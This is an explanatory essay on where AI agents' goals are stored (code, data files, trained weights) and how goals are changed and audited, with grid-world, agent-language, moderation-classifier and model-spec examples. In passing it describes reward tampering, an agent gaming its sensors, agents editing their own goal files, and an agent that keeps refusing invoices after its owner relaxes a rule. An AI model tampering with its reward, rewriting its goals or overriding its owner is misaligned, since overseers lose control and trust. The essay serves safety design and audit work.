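# Hardcoded, data-specified and derived goals in artificial agents, and how they are changed, audited and verified

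## Three forms a goal can take: code, data and derived

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robot controllers and the language-model assistants that write software. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, divides an agent into a goal specification, a policy generator that works out what to do, a memory, and an interface that determines which actions and observations are possible. Foster applies the term only to systems that generate their course of action while they run. This excludes, for instance, a Kubernetes operator, which is software that keeps a cluster of computers in a prescribed state by a fixed procedure. The wider, older usage suits a discussion of goals better, because the cluster software also has a target state, and someone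 had to decide where to specify it.

A goal, or objective, is whatever an agent uses to rank outcomes or to tell when it is done. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) surveys the goal types in agent programming and proposes that a goal represents the courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. The effort requirement distinguishes a goal from a written specification of desired behaviour, which also picks out preferred courses of events but which the program may never use.

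A utility function expresses the ranking in numbers, giving each possible history or outcome a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A reinforcement learner is an agent that tries to maximise a numerical signal, usually by trial and error, and a reward function is the rule that computes that signal. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far, and it may do this without rating anything.

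### One score in three versions

A small grid world makes the differences concrete. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a board of square cells with an agent, some rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. At every time step the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. Slightly generalised, the rule is

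score = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

with a = 1 and b = −1. This is the reward function. Its sum over a whole run is the utility function, and the sum favours speed: in a run of 20 steps, a diamond that arrives at step 5 counts 16 times and one that arrives at step 15 counts six times.

A programmer who wants an agent to pursue this score can put the two numbers straight into the program, next to a search routine that tries out sequences of moves and picks the best total:

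```
def score(diamonds, rocks):
    return 1 * diamonds + (-1) * rocks
```

This goal is hardcoded, so to make the agent also collect rocks, somebody has to change −1 to 1 in the source code, rebuild the program and restart it.

Or the program can fetch the numbers from a file when it starts:

```
a, b = read_numbers("goal.txt")
def score(diamonds, rocks):
    return a * diamonds + b * rocks
```

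A data-specified goal sits outside the program, which reads it while running. An agent that avoids rocks and one that hoards them can run the same program, so nobody can tell them apart from the program alone. In a variant by Everitt and colleagues, the two parameters are tiles on the board. Each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it, and visiting a "user" tile sets both to their intended values. An agent that maximises the reward it observes flips both to +1 and collects everything.

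In the trained version the programmer writes the score function, uses it to train a neural network on thousands of random boards, and then throws it away. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until high-scoring moves become likely. What remains is

```
move = network(weights, board)
```

This agent has a derived goal, one computed from another goal or from examples. Neither a nor b appears in the agent, so there is no −1 to change. Some of what the programmer intended may not have affected the weights. Suppose that none of the training boards contained a rock. Then b never affected a score, and training with b = −1 or b = 1 from the same random start would have produced identical weights. Those weights still determine what the agent does when it first meets a rock.

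A written goal can also differ from the goal in force, the one that governs the agent's choices. In the simplest case, someone edits goal.txt after the program has read it, and the running agent keeps pursuing the old goal until the next restart.

"Hardcoded" and "data-specified" describe where a goal is stored, while "derived" describes where it came from. A derived goal also has to be stored somewhere, so both kinds of description can apply to one goal. For example, a goal encoded in a neural network's weights is derived through training and stored as data.

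### Subgoals, reward models and trained policies

Planning produces the most transparent derived goals. To push a diamond to the right, the agent must first stand in the cell to its left. The planner computes this subgoal from the score and the map, without anyone having written it, and drops it when the push is over. The agent's reason for walking to that cell can be traced through the plan back to the score. However, a subgoal can omit constraints that its parent goal contains, and Foster asks which ones it inherits. In the grid, the subgoal specifies only a cell, so a route that pushes a rock into the goal area satisfies it, even though the parent goal penalises that with b = −1.

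A reward model is a reward function that developers fit to human judgements because, as Everitt and colleagues note, a good reward function is often hard to design from scratch. In the grid world, developers would show people pairs of finished boards and ask which is better. If people prefer a board with one diamond to an empty one, a is positive. If they prefer the empty board to one with a diamond and two rocks, a + 2b is below zero. Enough of these answers determine the ratio of a to b. Developers have also used demonstrations, verbal instructions and the user's own actions as evidence. The result is still a scoring rule, so an inspector can compute a score for any board. For boards that no human judge saw, the score may be a poor guide to what the judges would have preferred. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the implemented reward function, which produces the rewards the agent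 receives, from the intended one.

A trained policy gives an inspector less to examine, because it outputs a move but no rating of the board. Developers can also combine the two by fitting a reward model to human judgements and then training a policy on the model's scores. The policy's goal is then derived from those judgements in two steps, and either step can lose or distort part of what people expressed.

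### A state to reach or steps to carry out

Long before neural networks dominated the field, agent researchers argued about the distinction between declarative and procedural goals. A declarative goal describes a state to bring about, such as "a diamond is in the goal area", while a procedural goal consists of steps to carry out, such as "push right twice, then down". Both kinds can be hardcoded or read from a file, so this distinction is separate from the one between code and data. Historically, though, the arguments for declarative goals developed alongside the arguments for keeping goals outside the program.

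Both appear in the advice taker, a reasoning program that John McCarthy proposed in November 1958. McCarthy (1960) observed in *Programs with Common Sense* that in existing programs the formal system was the subject matter, while the methods for solving problems were built into the program. He wanted the methods, too, to be sentences that the machine could reason about. His example is a man at his desk at home who needs to get to the airport. The facts are premises such as at(I, desk) and at(car, home). The goal is another premise, want(at(I, airport)), which starts out alone on a "main list". Under a general rule, the program should perform an action if it can be performed now and a sequence that begins with it ultimately brings about something wanted. From the premises and this rule, the program deduces that it should walk to the car.

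Changing the destination requires only a different sentence, with no programming. McCarthy expected that instructing the machine would take little or no knowledge of its internals. He argued that declarative sentences have logical consequences, draw on what the machine already holds, and depend less on order, which makes afterthoughts easier to add. He conceded that imperative instructions run faster and assume no previous knowledge. The design also includes something similar to hardcoding, a short list of "standing orders" that would change only in a major revision of the system. The advice taker was a proposal that McCarthy had not begun to program. In the discussion of the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and objected to the assumption that a carelessly specified program would manage difficult tasks.

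Most working agent languages treat goals procedurally. Many follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes beliefs as the agent's information, which may be wrong, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. The language AgentSpeak has a notation for achievement goals, which name a condition the agent is to make true. In practice, as *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains, the agent handles such a goal by executing a plan whose body is a sequence of actions and subgoals.

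A stored plan is useful in a fast-changing environment because it saves lengthy deliberation. But Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues point out in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that a program that holds only the steps cannot check whether the goal has already been achieved, whether it has become impossible, or whether two goals interfere. They illustrate this with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Somebody moves the chair, so the cat goes by way of a shelf, finds food there and eats it. A cat that only executed steps would have walked past that food to the table. If somebody had moved the food from the table instead, it would have completed its plan on an empty table and counted that as success. The authors propose the construct Goal(s, P, f), which tells the agent to achieve the condition s using the plans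 P, and to give up if the condition f becomes true. The goal then does not fail just because one plan does.

The agent language GOAL, from the early 2000s, goes further in separating what the agent is after from what it does. de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, give each agent two databases, a belief base and a goal base, and a fixed set of conditional actions that consult both. Three constraints tie the databases together:

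- No goal may follow from what the agent already believes.
- Each goal must be consistent taken singly, although two goals may contradict each other, since the agent can achieve them at different times.
- Whatever follows logically from a goal is itself a goal, unless the agent already believes it or it breaks the consistency rule.

The `adopt` and `drop` actions change the goal base directly. Otherwise, a goal disappears only when the agent comes to believe it has achieved that goal.

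Their example, which they also prove correct, is a shopping agent with four rules. Roughly, if the agent has the goal that a book is bought and is on its home page, it goes to the bookshop's site; if it is on the site and the book is not in the cart, it searches for the book; if it is on the book's page, it puts the book in the cart; and if the book is in the cart, it pays. The rules name no titles. The user supplies them, in this case one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman, as a single goal that both books be bought. The rules still fire for each book separately because "the Dennett is bought" follows from "both are bought", and the third constraint therefore makes it a goal in its own right. The program is about a dozen lines long and contains fixed code, a data-specified goal and derived subgoals.

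Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that an agent can consist only of plans that happen to bring about its goals, but that representing goals explicitly lets it take on new ones at the request of its owner or of other agents. This is the benefit McCarthy had hoped for owners to have. They also resist equating procedural goals with plans, because "do either a or b" is a procedural goal and no single plan is identical with it. The boundary between declarative goals and plans is not sharp either. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge show in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* that certain patterns of ordinary AgentSpeak plans can define various types of declarative goal.

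### Why code and data can trade places

The line between code and data is softer still. McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp to make experiments with the advice taker easier, as McCarthy, in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I*, recounts, and in Lisp a program is itself a list that another program can take apart and rebuild. The point does not depend on Lisp. An interpreter is a program that takes two inputs, the text of another program and that program's input, and produces the output the other program would have produced:

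interpreter(program, input) = program(input)

An interpreter is a running program that reads other programs as data, so a goal that a programmer hardcodes in an interpreted language is also data that the interpreter reads from a file.

One can also go in the opposite direction and turn data into code. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 what logicians now call the s-m-n theorem. In its simplest case, it concerns a program p that takes two inputs, x and y. There is a mechanical procedure s which, given p and a particular value of x, constructs a new program that needs only y and behaves identically:

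s(p, x)(y) = p(x, y) for every y

*Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) describes partial evaluation as running a program in two steps. The first step specialises the program to the input already known, and the second runs the resulting program on the rest. The result is the same as running the original program on all the input, and if one never finishes, neither does the other. The purpose is speed, since the specialised program is often much faster.

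Applied to the grid world, the procedure takes the file-reading program together with a goal.txt that contains 1 and −1, and returns a program whose score function is simply

```
    return diamonds - rocks
```

The two numbers are now built into the program's arithmetic. If b had been 0, a thorough specialiser would have removed the code that counts rocks, and someone reading the result could not tell that rocks had ever been an option. This program and the one that reads the file make the same moves on every board, as long as nobody changes the file.

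Hardcoded and data-specified goals can produce the same behaviours, but they differ in who can change the goal, when the change takes effect, and which checks it has to pass first. A new constant in the source code has to pass whatever checks the organisation requires for new code, typically compilation, tests and review, and takes effect with the next release. A new number in goal.txt requires only permission to write to that file, and takes effect the next time the program reads it. If somebody types 1 instead of −1, the file still contains a valid pair of numbers, so only a check written for that purpose would catch the mistake. These are the usual ways to change a goal, but a compiled program is also a file, and someone with a hex editor, a tool for changing raw bytes, can alter a constant in it without editing the source code or going through review.

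Which part of a system counts as "the goal" depends on how someone describes the system. In the grid world with parameter tiles, stepping on a tile is an ordinary move. Everitt and colleagues stress that the standard mathematical model of such a world, which has only states, actions and rewards, cannot represent that move as tampering with the reward function. Someone first has to designate the tiles as the reward function and specify what the agent may do to them.

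### The layers of a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that continues text. By itself it keeps no memory and takes no actions. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, often called a harness or scaffold, runs it in a loop. The program assembles a text, the model continues it, and the program carries out any action specified in the continuation and adds the result to the next text. A goal can enter this loop at several points.

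The harness is conventional code, so whatever it enforces, such as a step limit or a list of permitted tools, is hardcoded. The system prompt, a text placed before the conversation to direct the model's behaviour, is harder to classify. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), agents commonly come with a built-in prompt in which the vendor defines the agent's persona and rules. Users typically cannot modify it, although some agents allow customisation through configuration files. The model receives this prompt as input, but for the user it works like code, since it changes when the vendor ships a new version. A single prompt can also combine hardcoded and data-specified parts. The harness described in *L3M* (2026) assembles the system prompt at start-up from a persona's Markdown (lightly formatted text) files, the harness's own description of what the agent may do, and a set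 of operating instructions that the persona can replace. That description is included in every copy of the harness, while the persona files have their own version history and people can edit, branch and merge them.

Such persona files are goal files, which are text files loaded into the model's context that state the agent's role, values or instructions. They are clear examples of data-specified goals. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, uses several. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md contains operating instructions and priorities, SOUL.md the persona and behavioural boundaries, and IDENTITY.md the name and self-description. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the default AGENTS.md, which instructs the agent to read SOUL.md at the start of each session and describes that file as "this is who you are".

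Harnesses differ in when an edit to a goal file takes effect. OpenClaw inserts its files into the context on every turn, so an edit takes effect on the next turn. It also cuts off each file at a configurable limit, 20,000 characters by default, so rules beyond the limit do not reach the model through this channel. L3M fixes the prompt at start-up. *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps the SOUL.md file, which contains the agent's role and persistent constraints, fixed for the lifetime of an agent instance, but allows the instructions for the current workspace to change during a session.

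Harnesses also differ in who can make the edit. OpenClaw agents can modify their own configuration. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has a SOUL.md file that is marked read-only by its last line, "Don't modify this file. Read only." A few lines earlier, the same file describes the agent's files as its memory and instructs the agent to update them. This kind of restriction depends on the model following it. A file permission set in the operating system would be a hardcoded check, which would hold however the model interpreted the text.

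Agents of this type also derive goals by planning. A main agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which starts with a fresh context and takes its system prompt from its own definition file. The sub-agent then has a data-specified persona and a derived task.

| Layer | Form of the goal in it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Hardcoded | With a new version of the program |
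| System prompt | Hardcoded where the vendor's text ships with the program, data-specified where it comes from configuration files | With a new version, or at the next start-up |
| Goal files | Data-specified | At the next turn, session or start-up, depending on the harness |
| Task handed to a sub-agent | Derived, by planning | As soon as the main agent hands over a new task |
| Weights | Derived, by training; stored as data | When somebody loads different weights |

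The weights are literally data, since they sit in a file outside the program, which reads them when it starts. But nobody wrote them as a statement of what the agent should pursue, and nobody can find such a statement by opening the file. They are stored like goal.txt but were produced by training, like the grid-world policy. For most purposes their origin matters more, because being able to overwrite the file is of little use to someone who does not know which numbers to write.

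The weights also determine how much the text in the other layers affects what the agent does. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a BDI agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in persistent stores and consults them together whenever it acts, so they are jointly available by construction. By contrast, Foster notes that a language-model agent interprets a web page or an e-mail with the same machinery as an instruction from its owner, so no structural feature separates an observation from a command. The file-reading program for the grid world contains a line that multiplies the number of diamonds by the value of `a` in the file. A harness has no equivalent line for SOUL.md. It adds the text to the model's context, and whether that text governs the next action depends on the trained weights.

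## Choosing where to put a goal

A designer can choose between these forms by asking five questions. Can anyone write the goal down exactly? How often will it change? Who should be able to change it? How much harm would a faulty change do? Can the agent or an outsider get access to the place where it is stored? An early answer sometimes makes the later questions irrelevant. For example, if nobody can write the goal down exactly, there is little point in comparing hardcoding it with storing it in a data file.

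### Can anyone write it down?

Chess is an easy case. The rules define a win, a short function can recognise one, and the definition will not change, so the goal belongs in the code. The grid-world score is nearly as easy, because the program already counts the diamonds and rocks. Only the values of a and b are uncertain, and those can go in a file.

The same goal is much harder to write for a robot in a real warehouse, which sees through cameras instead of reading the grid world's board. A planner needs a number for every future it considers, so the designer has to write a function that takes a possible future and returns the number of diamonds in the goal area. If the function takes camera images as input, the designer has to know in advance how a diamond looks from every angle and in every light, and the function won't count a diamond hidden behind a box. A robot maximising this score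 could benefit from keeping its cameras on the diamonds it already had and never fetching another. Replacing a camera could also break the function.

Alternatively, the function could take as input the robot's internal estimate of the state of the world, which includes things out of view. But in a robot that learns, training produces that estimate, so the designer would have to know which of its numbers will represent diamonds before training determines this. Further learning could also change which numbers represent diamonds, and the fixed function would then count something else.

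Some AI researchers conclude that nobody can hardcode a complex goal for a complex world, and that agents with such goals will need a utility function fitted to examples. They see it as an advantage that people could correct a learned function after deployment by supplying more examples. Hardcoding such a goal is difficult, but nobody has proved it impossible, and the conclusion is open to several objections.

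A learned utility function is most reliable near its training examples, so a planner that searches thousands of futures for the highest score will tend to find ones that the function overrates. An agent that maximises a strange utility function is still consistent by the standard of that function. If it was meant to produce diamonds, it might competently pursue the sensor readings that used to accompany them. This weakens the argument that such a planner would act incoherently and so do limited damage.

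A learned goal is not necessarily open to change. A developer can fit a function to examples once, freeze it, and build an ordinary planner around it. If the function keeps learning, new examples can correct it, but they can also make it drift. The argument also does not distinguish between several things that can be learned, such as a model of the reward, a forecast of future reward and a goal that the agent plans towards. A reason to learn one is not necessarily a reason to learn the others.

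The argument leaves out an option that language models make possible, which is to write "store the diamonds and don't damage anything valuable" in a file and rely on a trained network to interpret "damage" and "valuable". The text is then data-specified, while its interpretation is derived. In practice, many designers now choose between writing a goal in ordinary language and training it into a model.

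### How often will it change, and who should change it?

Storing a goal in a file is worthwhile only if the goal will change many times, because somebody has to design the file's format, write the code that reads it and build checks for mistakes. Changing a goal usually takes the most effort when it has been trained in. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers traditionally build a safety classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe. They collect thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier infers the policy from the labels without ever being given it. When the policy changes, they have to train the classifier again.

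Code suits a limit that customers should not be able to lift, since a new version has to pass review. A file suits goals that belong to people who do not program, or that differ between customers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, classify text using a policy that the developer supplies along with it. OpenAI gives the examples of a video-game forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site screening out reviews that look fake. Both can use the same model with different policies. If the policies were in the weights, each site would need its own labelled examples and training run.

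### What does a faulty change cost?

A small calculation shows how speed trades off against risk. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that changing a goal in code costs 500 in delay and carries a 1% chance of a fault, while changing it in a file costs 10 in delay and carries a 5% chance of the same fault. If the fault costs F, the expected cost of one change is

code: 500 + 0.01 × F

file: 10 + 0.05 × F

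The two costs are equal when 0.04 × F = 490, or F = 12,250. The file is cheaper when F is lower than that, and the code is cheaper when F is higher. If a shop's agent might offer the wrong discount for an afternoon, at a cost of 2,000, a change costs 520 in code and 110 in a file. If a robot might drive into the shelving, at a cost of 100,000, a change costs 1,500 in code and 5,010 in a file.

The number of changes does not affect the break-even point, since it multiplies both sides equally, but it does determine whether the savings cover the cost of setting up the file. With the shop's figures, the file saves 410 per change, so ten changes recover the 4,100 cost of building a file format and validator.

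The calculation assumes that changes to data get fewer checks than changes to code. That was true at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Its Falcon sensor, which runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, receives both code updates and configuration updates. The configuration data is a fair stand-in for a data-specified goal because it specifies which behaviour the sensor should observe, detect or prevent.

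CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes more extensive checks for code than for new detection rules. Code went through unit, integration, performance and stress tests. The company then ran it on its own machines, released it to early adopters and then offered it to everyone, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules went through an automated validator and then into production, without a staged rollout. Microsoft's certification programme also tested each new Windows sensor, but only with the rule files that were current at the time.

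On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew the faulty update at 05:27. By then it had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet connected but did not repair those that had already crashed. The number of sensors online had returned to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July. The ease of reversing a data change is therefore a poor guide to F when the fault disables the machine that must read the correction.

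The technical cause makes the case less one-sided. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a sensor release in February had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The tests missed the mismatch, partly because every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. One of the July rules had a specific criterion in that field. The validator passed the rule because it had been written on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

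So the code checks had missed a fault in the code, and a data change exposed it almost five months later. One incident can't establish whether 5% and 1% are realistic, or even which figure this fault should count towards. But it shows that the risk of a data change depends partly on the program that reads the data, so a validator that inspects only the file can pass one that crashes the program. CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The company also tests every new rule, releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

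Suppose that, in the invented example, both kinds of change go out in stages that stop a fault after one machine in a hundred. If F is the cost of a fault that reaches every machine, the expected costs become 500 + 0.0001 × F and 10 + 0.0005 × F, and the break-even value of F rises a hundredfold, to 1,225,000. This ignores the delay that staging adds. Even so, a designer who wants the speed of changing a goal in a file may gain more from limiting how far a bad file can spread than from moving the goal into code.

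### Can the agent or an outsider reach it?

Where the goal file is stored also matters, because if the agent can write to it, anyone who can persuade the agent can change it too. That may be acceptable for a preferred tone of voice or a list of favourite suppliers, which it is useful to let the agent update, but not for a spending limit. The designer can still use a file for the limit by storing it under an account the agent cannot use, or on a server that only returns its contents. Code is not automatically safer, since an agent that writes software may have permission to edit the repository that contains its own harness. If the goal is in the model's weights, anyone with access to the weights file can replace the whole model.

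### A policy in the prompt or in the weights

Content moderation provides the best comparisons of written and trained goals, because developers can put the same policy into either form. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 100%.

OpenAI's own tests of its policy-reading models gave modest results. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of the items, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the open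 models. OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the time and computing the model needs make it hard to run on all of a platform's content.

A year later, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, measured the difference. Their classifier has a policy with 14 categories of harm in its weights. It reads no policy and writes no text, and it returns a score for each category. They gave the same policy in writing to several other models, including these three:

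| Model | Where the policy is | Computing per item, relative to Iris | F1, requests | F1, responses | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Weights | 1.0 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Prompt | 3.2 | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Prompt | 5.3 | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
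| Qwen3.8-27B | Prompt | 14.2 | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% |

The last two columns apply when a model may flag at most 5% of safe items, as a team with few human reviewers might require. The trained classifier performs much better under this limit because its scores are spread out, so the team can raise the threshold gradually. The reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit misses many true violations.

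Ovalle and colleagues, who made Iris, also built this benchmark around the policy they had trained into it, which probably favours their classifier. Results on public benchmarks are closer. After they removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, Iris averaged 94.1% on requests, DeepSeek 94.0% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 86.2%. They used DeepSeek and one other competitor to decide which items to remove, so this comparison may favour those competitors. Together, the results suggest that a strong general model with a written policy can come close to a trained classifier on ordinary requests, using several times as much computation, but does worse when false alarms have to be rare.

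A written policy has the advantage when the policy changes. Ovalle and colleagues trained Iris on 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 that a larger model had scored. Redefining one of the categories would require new labels and another training run, while a team with a written policy would edit a paragraph. For illustration, suppose that new labels and training cost 6,000 per policy change, and that reading a written policy costs an extra 0.0003 per item. Training is then cheaper only if more than 20 million items arrive between policy changes.

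That comparison assumes that editing the paragraph changes the verdicts, but often it doesn't. *LPG* (2026) tested this with texts that violated a policy, deleting only the violated rule from the prompt so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this kind of work, switched in only 36%. For many of these texts, then, the models were acting on a goal other than the written policy.

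Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found something similar with posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, a model trained on a fixed list of harms, reached an F1 of 0.14 on a random sample of posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised that to 0.24, but the general model it was derived from reached 0.44 with the same policy. Llama Guard was built to check conversations with chatbots, so the unfamiliar material may explain some of the gap. Still, like the deletion test, these results suggest that training one policy into a model can make it less responsive to another. A designer who expects to change the policy should therefore be wary of a specialised model, even if it accepts written instructions.

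Anyone who chooses a written policy should test whether editing the policy changes the model's verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this for images by presenting the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A model that relies on its training and ignores the policy in its prompt cannot get both right.

A policy that is hard to put into words can also go into the prompt as examples. Majumdar and colleagues compared prompts containing the full text of Bluesky's policy with prompts containing ten past decisions for each label. The best model scored 0.60 with the text and 0.59 with the examples. But the examples, many of them with images, made each query longer and raised the cost 2.7-fold for one commercial model and 32-fold for another. Where a usable written policy exists, examples in the prompt don't seem to be worth the extra cost.

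Reading categories at runtime does not always require a large model, and retraining does not always damage what a model learned earlier. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads the names and descriptions of its categories at runtime. It came within 1.7 F1 points of the strongest competitor at classifying prompts, although the competing models were 23 to 90 times larger. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a safety model trained in two stages, with new rules added in the second. After the second stage, it scored about equally well on old and new rules. However, that model also reads the rules at runtime, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that exists only in the weights.

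### Fixed limits around adjustable instructions

In many systems, the five questions have different answers for different parts of the goal. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices can have its payment limit in code, with the harness refusing any payment above 1,000. Its preferred suppliers can be listed in a file that the accounts department edits. The model's training supplies the rest, including how to recognise a suspicious invoice. A mistake in the file might send an order to the wrong supplier, but the harness would still refuse a payment of 50,000.

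Moderation systems use similar mixtures. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a built-in list of harms that also accepts a custom policy in plain text. It can return a quick verdict or first write out how the policy applies. Teams using Iris can set a separate threshold for each category. This lets them make the classifier stricter about fraud without retraining it, but not change its definition of fraud. In sensitive areas such as biology, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then judges against a written policy. OpenAI can change that policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it often launches a model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This flexibility takes a lot of computing, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

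The companies that develop the most capable language models apply the same idea to a model's whole behaviour. Several now publish a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have had little independent guidance on how to write one.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which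 one prevails.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, illustrates the two kinds of rule. Hard rules, most of them prohibitions, apply whatever a user or developer asks, so the model should refuse to help make a bomb. Defaults apply until somebody changes them. For example, the model should not normally be abusive, but it should generally roast a user who asks for it. The October revision updated the chain of command and added some defaults. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in practice.

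Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has fewer rigid rules. According to The Decoder, it reserves them for "hard constraints" and otherwise relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic expects broad principles to carry over better to new situations. Fortune (2026) reports that one hard constraint is never to give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. Within such limits, the model takes direction from three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice or cybersecurity. Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

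In both documents, "fixed" describes who may override a rule, not whether a programmer has written it into the software. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data, and during training the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. OpenAI likewise trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets. A hard constraint is therefore a derived goal in the weights, like the model's politeness, and it holds only as far as the training succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that the model's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

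A designer who needs a limit that does not depend on the model's training has to enforce it outside the model. A spending limit is simple to enforce this way, because the harness only has to compare the payment with the limit. No such comparison can identify "meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack". A separate classifier can screen for it, as OpenAI's do, but the classifier is also a trained network, and somebody has to choose its threshold.

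## Finding out what goal an agent has

The goal in force may differ from the one that somebody wrote down or tried to train in, so anyone who has to vouch for an agent first has to find out which goal that is. An audit is an inspection to establish what goal an agent has and how it came to have it. It can proceed in four steps:

1. List everything that can affect how the agent ranks outcomes.
2. Trace which of these items the agent loads, in which version and in what order.
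3. Read the items that a person can read.
4. Change one item at a time and see whether the behaviour follows.

For the grid-world program that reads its two numbers from goal.txt, the list consists of the score function, the search routine, the file, and the code that opens it. The trace might show that the program opens a different goal.txt from the one its owner showed the auditor, perhaps because someone started it from another directory. The right file contains a = 1 and b = −1. To check that these numbers control the moves, the auditor changes b to 1, restarts the program and sees whether the agent starts pushing rocks into the goal area. The test board has to contain rocks, because without them both values of b lead to the same moves, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the program ignores the file.

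### What code, data and weights allow

A hardcoded goal is the easiest kind to audit because the auditor can read it in the source code. If the programmers used version control, which records successive versions of a program, the auditor can also find out who changed which line and when. The auditor still has to check that the running program came from that source code, since someone may have altered the compiled file directly. If the build process gives identical output each time, the auditor can rebuild the program and compare the result with the installed file. For some classical agent programs, the auditor can also prove how the program will behave.

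A goal in a data file is at least as easy to read as a hardcoded one, but the auditor also has to show that the agent loaded that version of the file and obeyed it. Outsiders can read a published system prompt, such as those xAI released after an incident with its chatbot Grok, but they can't tell from it which version a particular conversation used. A language-model agent has no line of code that makes it obey a file, so the evidence that it obeyed has to come from the fourth step.

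Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices has a rule in SOUL.md against paying suppliers who are not on the approved list. An auditor makes a copy of the agent that cannot move real money, and gives it 20 invoices from unlisted suppliers with the rule in place and the same 20 without it. One run with the rule and one without would not be enough, because a language model's output varies. If the agent refuses 19 invoices with the rule and four without it, the rule is causing most of the refusals. If it refuses 19 with the rule and 18 without it, most of the refusals have another cause, probably the model's training, and the agent may go on refusing even if the owner later relaxes the rule. These numbers are invented, but the deletion test in *LPG* was an experiment of this kind.

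Changing one item at a time can also miss a rule that matters. If AGENTS.md repeats the rule about suppliers, deleting either copy doesn't change the behaviour, and the auditor has to delete both to see that the agent depended on the rule. Ten items make 45 pairs, so in practice the auditor has to use the reading step to choose which combinations to test.

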